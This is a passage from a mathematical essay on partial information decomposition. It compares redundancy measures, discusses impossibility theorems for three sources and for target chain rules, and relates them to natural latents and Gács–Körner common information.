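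Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, give a formula for two sources that needs no search. They replace X1 with a variable X1′ that has the same joint distribution with T but is independent of X2 given T, and define redundancy as I(X1′;X2). For the AND target, X1′ and X2 are fair bits that differ with probability 1/3, so the redundancy is 0.082 bits. The original X1 and X2 are independent, so this dependence comes from replacing X1 with X1′.

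Their formula can also undercount the bits that a redund carries. Let X1 and X2 be identical fair bits, and let T be a copy of them that flips with probability 0.1. Either source is a redund that gives 0.531 bits about T, and the other source adds nothing. But X1′ and X2 are separate noisy copies of T, which differ 18 per cent of the time, so the formula gives only 0.320 bits of redundancy. Each source then appears to have 0.211 bits of unique information, and the synergy is −0.211 bits. Lyu and colleagues prove that the formula satisfies all the axioms on their list, but these require only the redundancy, not the unique information or synergy, to be nonnegative.

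The table compares the measures in bits. The last three columns have the copied pair as the target.

| Measure of redundancy | AND of independent bits | Copy of independent bits | Copy of noisy binary pair, p = 0.1 | Copy of shared bit with private noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 0.311 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.123 | 0.415 | 0.784 | 1.415 |
| BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0.531 | 1 |
| Auxiliary variable | 0.123 | 0 | 0.531 | 1 |
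| Two-source formula | 0.082 | 0 | 0.531 | 1 |
| Kolchinsky's measure | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Common-part measure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pair in the last column has an exact natural latent, S, so the measures that satisfy the identity axiom give the same value as the two measures that equal K for a copied pair. For the noisy binary pair, which has no exact natural latent, the two groups differ by 0.531 bits.

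### Three sources and the identity axiom

*Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (2014) leaves open whether one measure could have all the proposed properties. In the same year, Rauh and colleagues proved that, for three sources, no measure can satisfy the Williams–Beer axioms, local positivity and the identity axiom together.

Their counterexample uses the parity triple (where X3 = X1⊕X2), with a copy of all three bits as the target.

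1. The sources are independent in pairs, and the target is equivalent to any two of them. By the identity axiom, no two sources have any redundancy, so by monotonicity the three together have none either.
2. X1 and the pair (X2, X3) share 1 bit, because the pair determines X1. The identity axiom therefore puts a 1-bit atom at {1}{23}. By symmetry, there are also 1-bit atoms at {2}{13} and {3}{12}.
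3. These three atoms add up to 3 bits, and all of them are below {12}{13}{23}. The redundancy there cannot exceed the 2 bits of entropy in the target, so the atom at {12}{13}{23} is at most −1 bit.

I_min avoids the contradiction by violating the identity axiom. It assigns 1 bit of redundancy to all three sources together, although any two of them are independent.

Matthias and colleagues strengthen the theorem by requiring the identity axiom only for independent sources, dropping the monotonicity assumption and extending the result to any larger number of sources. They also point out that the original proof relied on an unstated assumption, *re-encoding invariance*, which means that renaming the variables' values makes no difference. With only two sources, the conditions do not conflict, and BROJA satisfies them all.

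The parity triple still has an exact weak natural latent, the full 2-bit state. X1, X2 and X3 are each weak redunds with 1 bit of entropy. Their joint entropy is 2 bits, although their individual entropies add up to 3. The contradiction comes from treating the three bits as separate parts of a total, which is not part of the theory of natural latents. Alice and Bob can therefore still be certain of sharing the full state.

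### A chain rule that depends on the order

The identity axiom is not the only source of trouble. Matthias and colleagues also prove that, even with two sources, no PID can have all three of these properties:

- Local positivity.
- Re-encoding invariance.
- A *target chain rule*, which makes the redundancy about (T1, T2) equal to the redundancy about T1 plus the redundancy about T2 given T1.

Mutual information has a counterpart of each property, so the theorem shows that PID cannot simply inherit them.

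The proof uses two independent fair bits, X1 and X2, and their exclusive-or, Z. It applies the chain rule to the target (X1, Z) in both orders.

1. Start with X1. X2 gives no information about X1, so there is no redundancy. Once X1 is known, the source X1 has nothing to add about Z, so there is still none. The total is zero.
2. Start with Z. Neither source alone gives any information about Z, so there is no redundancy. Once Z is known, either source determines X1, so they share 1 bit. The total is 1 bit.

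Listing the target as (Z, X1) instead of (X1, Z) changes the answer, although it should not. Two weaker requirements can also replace local positivity: a source independent of the target must share no information about it, and two sources that each determine the target must share all the information about it.

In Matthias and colleagues' comparison, the measures that satisfy both the chain rule and re-encoding invariance violate the first of these weaker requirements. For an exclusive-or target, the shared-exclusions measure gives a redundancy of −0.585 bits, although each source is independent of the target. When both sources are 0, for example, the target is 0. The shared statement that at least one source is 0 leaves three possible outcomes, and the target is 0 in only one of them. The statement therefore lowers the probability of the true value from 1/2 to 1/3, and Matthias and colleagues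 interpret the negative redundancy as misinformation.

The theorem does not rule out any natural latent. The proof that a mediator determines every redund uses the ordinary chain rule for mutual information and does not need a chain rule for redundancy. Renaming values also does not affect natural latents, since their conditions depend only on probabilities.

The example does show how background knowledge can guarantee shared information. Without Z, Alice and Bob need not share anything about X1 and X2. If both learn Z before explaining the sources, each source determines the other, so X1 becomes an exact natural latent and each agent's mediator must determine it. The guaranteed information about the pair therefore rises from zero to 1 bit, even though Z is independent of each source separately.

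### Two systems with the same atoms

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) argue in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* that the lattice itself causes the problem, whatever axioms we choose. They use systems made of simple bits, where each group of sources either determines a bit of the target or is independent of it. Each bit's label then follows from which groups determine it.

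Their first system consists of three independent parity triples, and each source holds one bit from each triple. The target consists of one bit from each triple, each held by a different source. It therefore has one bit at {1}{23}, one at {2}{13} and one at {3}{12}. The three target bits are independent, so the sources give 3 bits of information about the target.

Their second system adds the constraint that the third target bit is the exclusive-or of the other two. The same groups still determine each target bit, so the system's atoms are unchanged. But the sources now give only 2 bits about the target. No formula can recover the total from the atoms alone, because the same atoms go with a total of 3 bits in the first system and 2 bits in the second. A similar theorem in the 2025 paper compares the first system with a single parity triple.

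This result depends on how Lyu and colleagues assign the atoms. Matthias and colleagues define a PID as a set of atoms that add up to the mutual information, so two systems with identical atoms must have the same mutual information. They object that a scheme without this requirement does not decompose mutual information. The example therefore shows that atoms cannot both match these recovery patterns and add up to the mutual information.

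The two systems cause no difficulty for Alice and Bob. In both, any two sources determine the third, so the full state of the sources is an exact weak natural latent. Explaining all three sources requires all 6 bits of the state in the first system and all 5 bits in the second. The joint distribution, which both agents know, includes the constraint that the lattice labels don't capture.

Lyu and colleagues also suggest a fix for decomposing the entropy of three variables without a separate target. They define the redundancy of all three variables as their Gács–Körner common information and the redundancy of each pair as its mutual information, and they change the rule for summing the atoms. For the parity triple, the new rule counts only two of the three 1-bit atoms, which gives the correct total of 2 bits.

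The repair can produce negative atoms because it combines a quantity that is carried by a variable with one that often isn't carried by any variable. For example, the three noisy copies of a hidden bit have no common part, but each pair has 0.531 bits of mutual information. Two of the copies together give 0.621 bits about the third, while their separate mutual information with it adds up to 1.062 bits. Their synergy atom is therefore 0.621 − 1.062 = −0.441 bits.

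### Shared bits that no variable carries

The obstacle that does affect natural latents appears with only two sources and a copied pair as the target. Solving the PID equations for synergy gives

S = R + I(X1,X2;T) − I(X1;T) − I(X2;T).

When T = (X1, X2), the mutual informations become H(X1,X2), H(X1) and H(X2), so

S = R − I(X1;X2).

Local positivity therefore requires the redundancy about a copied pair to be at least I(X1;X2), but an exact redund can carry at most K bits. If K is less than I(X1;X2), a nonnegative decomposition must include redundant bits that no exact redund carries.

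The common-part measure counts only bits that an exact redund carries, so its synergy for a copied pair is K − I(X1;X2), the negative of G's mediation error. The measure therefore gives a nonnegative decomposition of the pair if and only if the pair has an exact natural latent. For the noisy binary pair, the synergy is −0.531 bits. Banerjee and Griffith study more generally how redundancy relates to common information in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*.

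*A Logarithmic Decomposition for Information* (2023) describes the same gap in terms of sets. It represents each variable as a set of small pieces of information, and the mutual information of two variables as the overlap of their sets. This overlap may not be the set of any variable. The Gács–Körner common information corresponds to the largest part of the overlap that is the set of a variable.

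Allowing small errors can close the gap. By the identity that links the errors of a latent, a latent with mediation error δ and total stochastic redundancy error r carries

I(X1;X2) − δ + r

bits about the observables. A good approximate natural latent therefore carries almost exactly the mutual information, and each observable almost determines what it carries. The fair bit with 1 per cent of its copies replaced is an example, since X1 has a redundancy error of only 0.045 bits although K is zero. For this pair, the bits that the identity axiom counts as redundant do have a variable that nearly carries them.

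Other pairs have no such variable, even approximately. One example is a pair of strings made up of 10,000 independent noisy binary pairs with p = 0.1. The strings have about 5,310 bits of mutual information, and any measure that satisfies the identity axiom counts all of it as redundant when the target is a copy of both strings. But by Witsenhausen's bound, if two observers each see one string and compute a balanced bit from it, their bits cannot match more than 90 per cent of the time.
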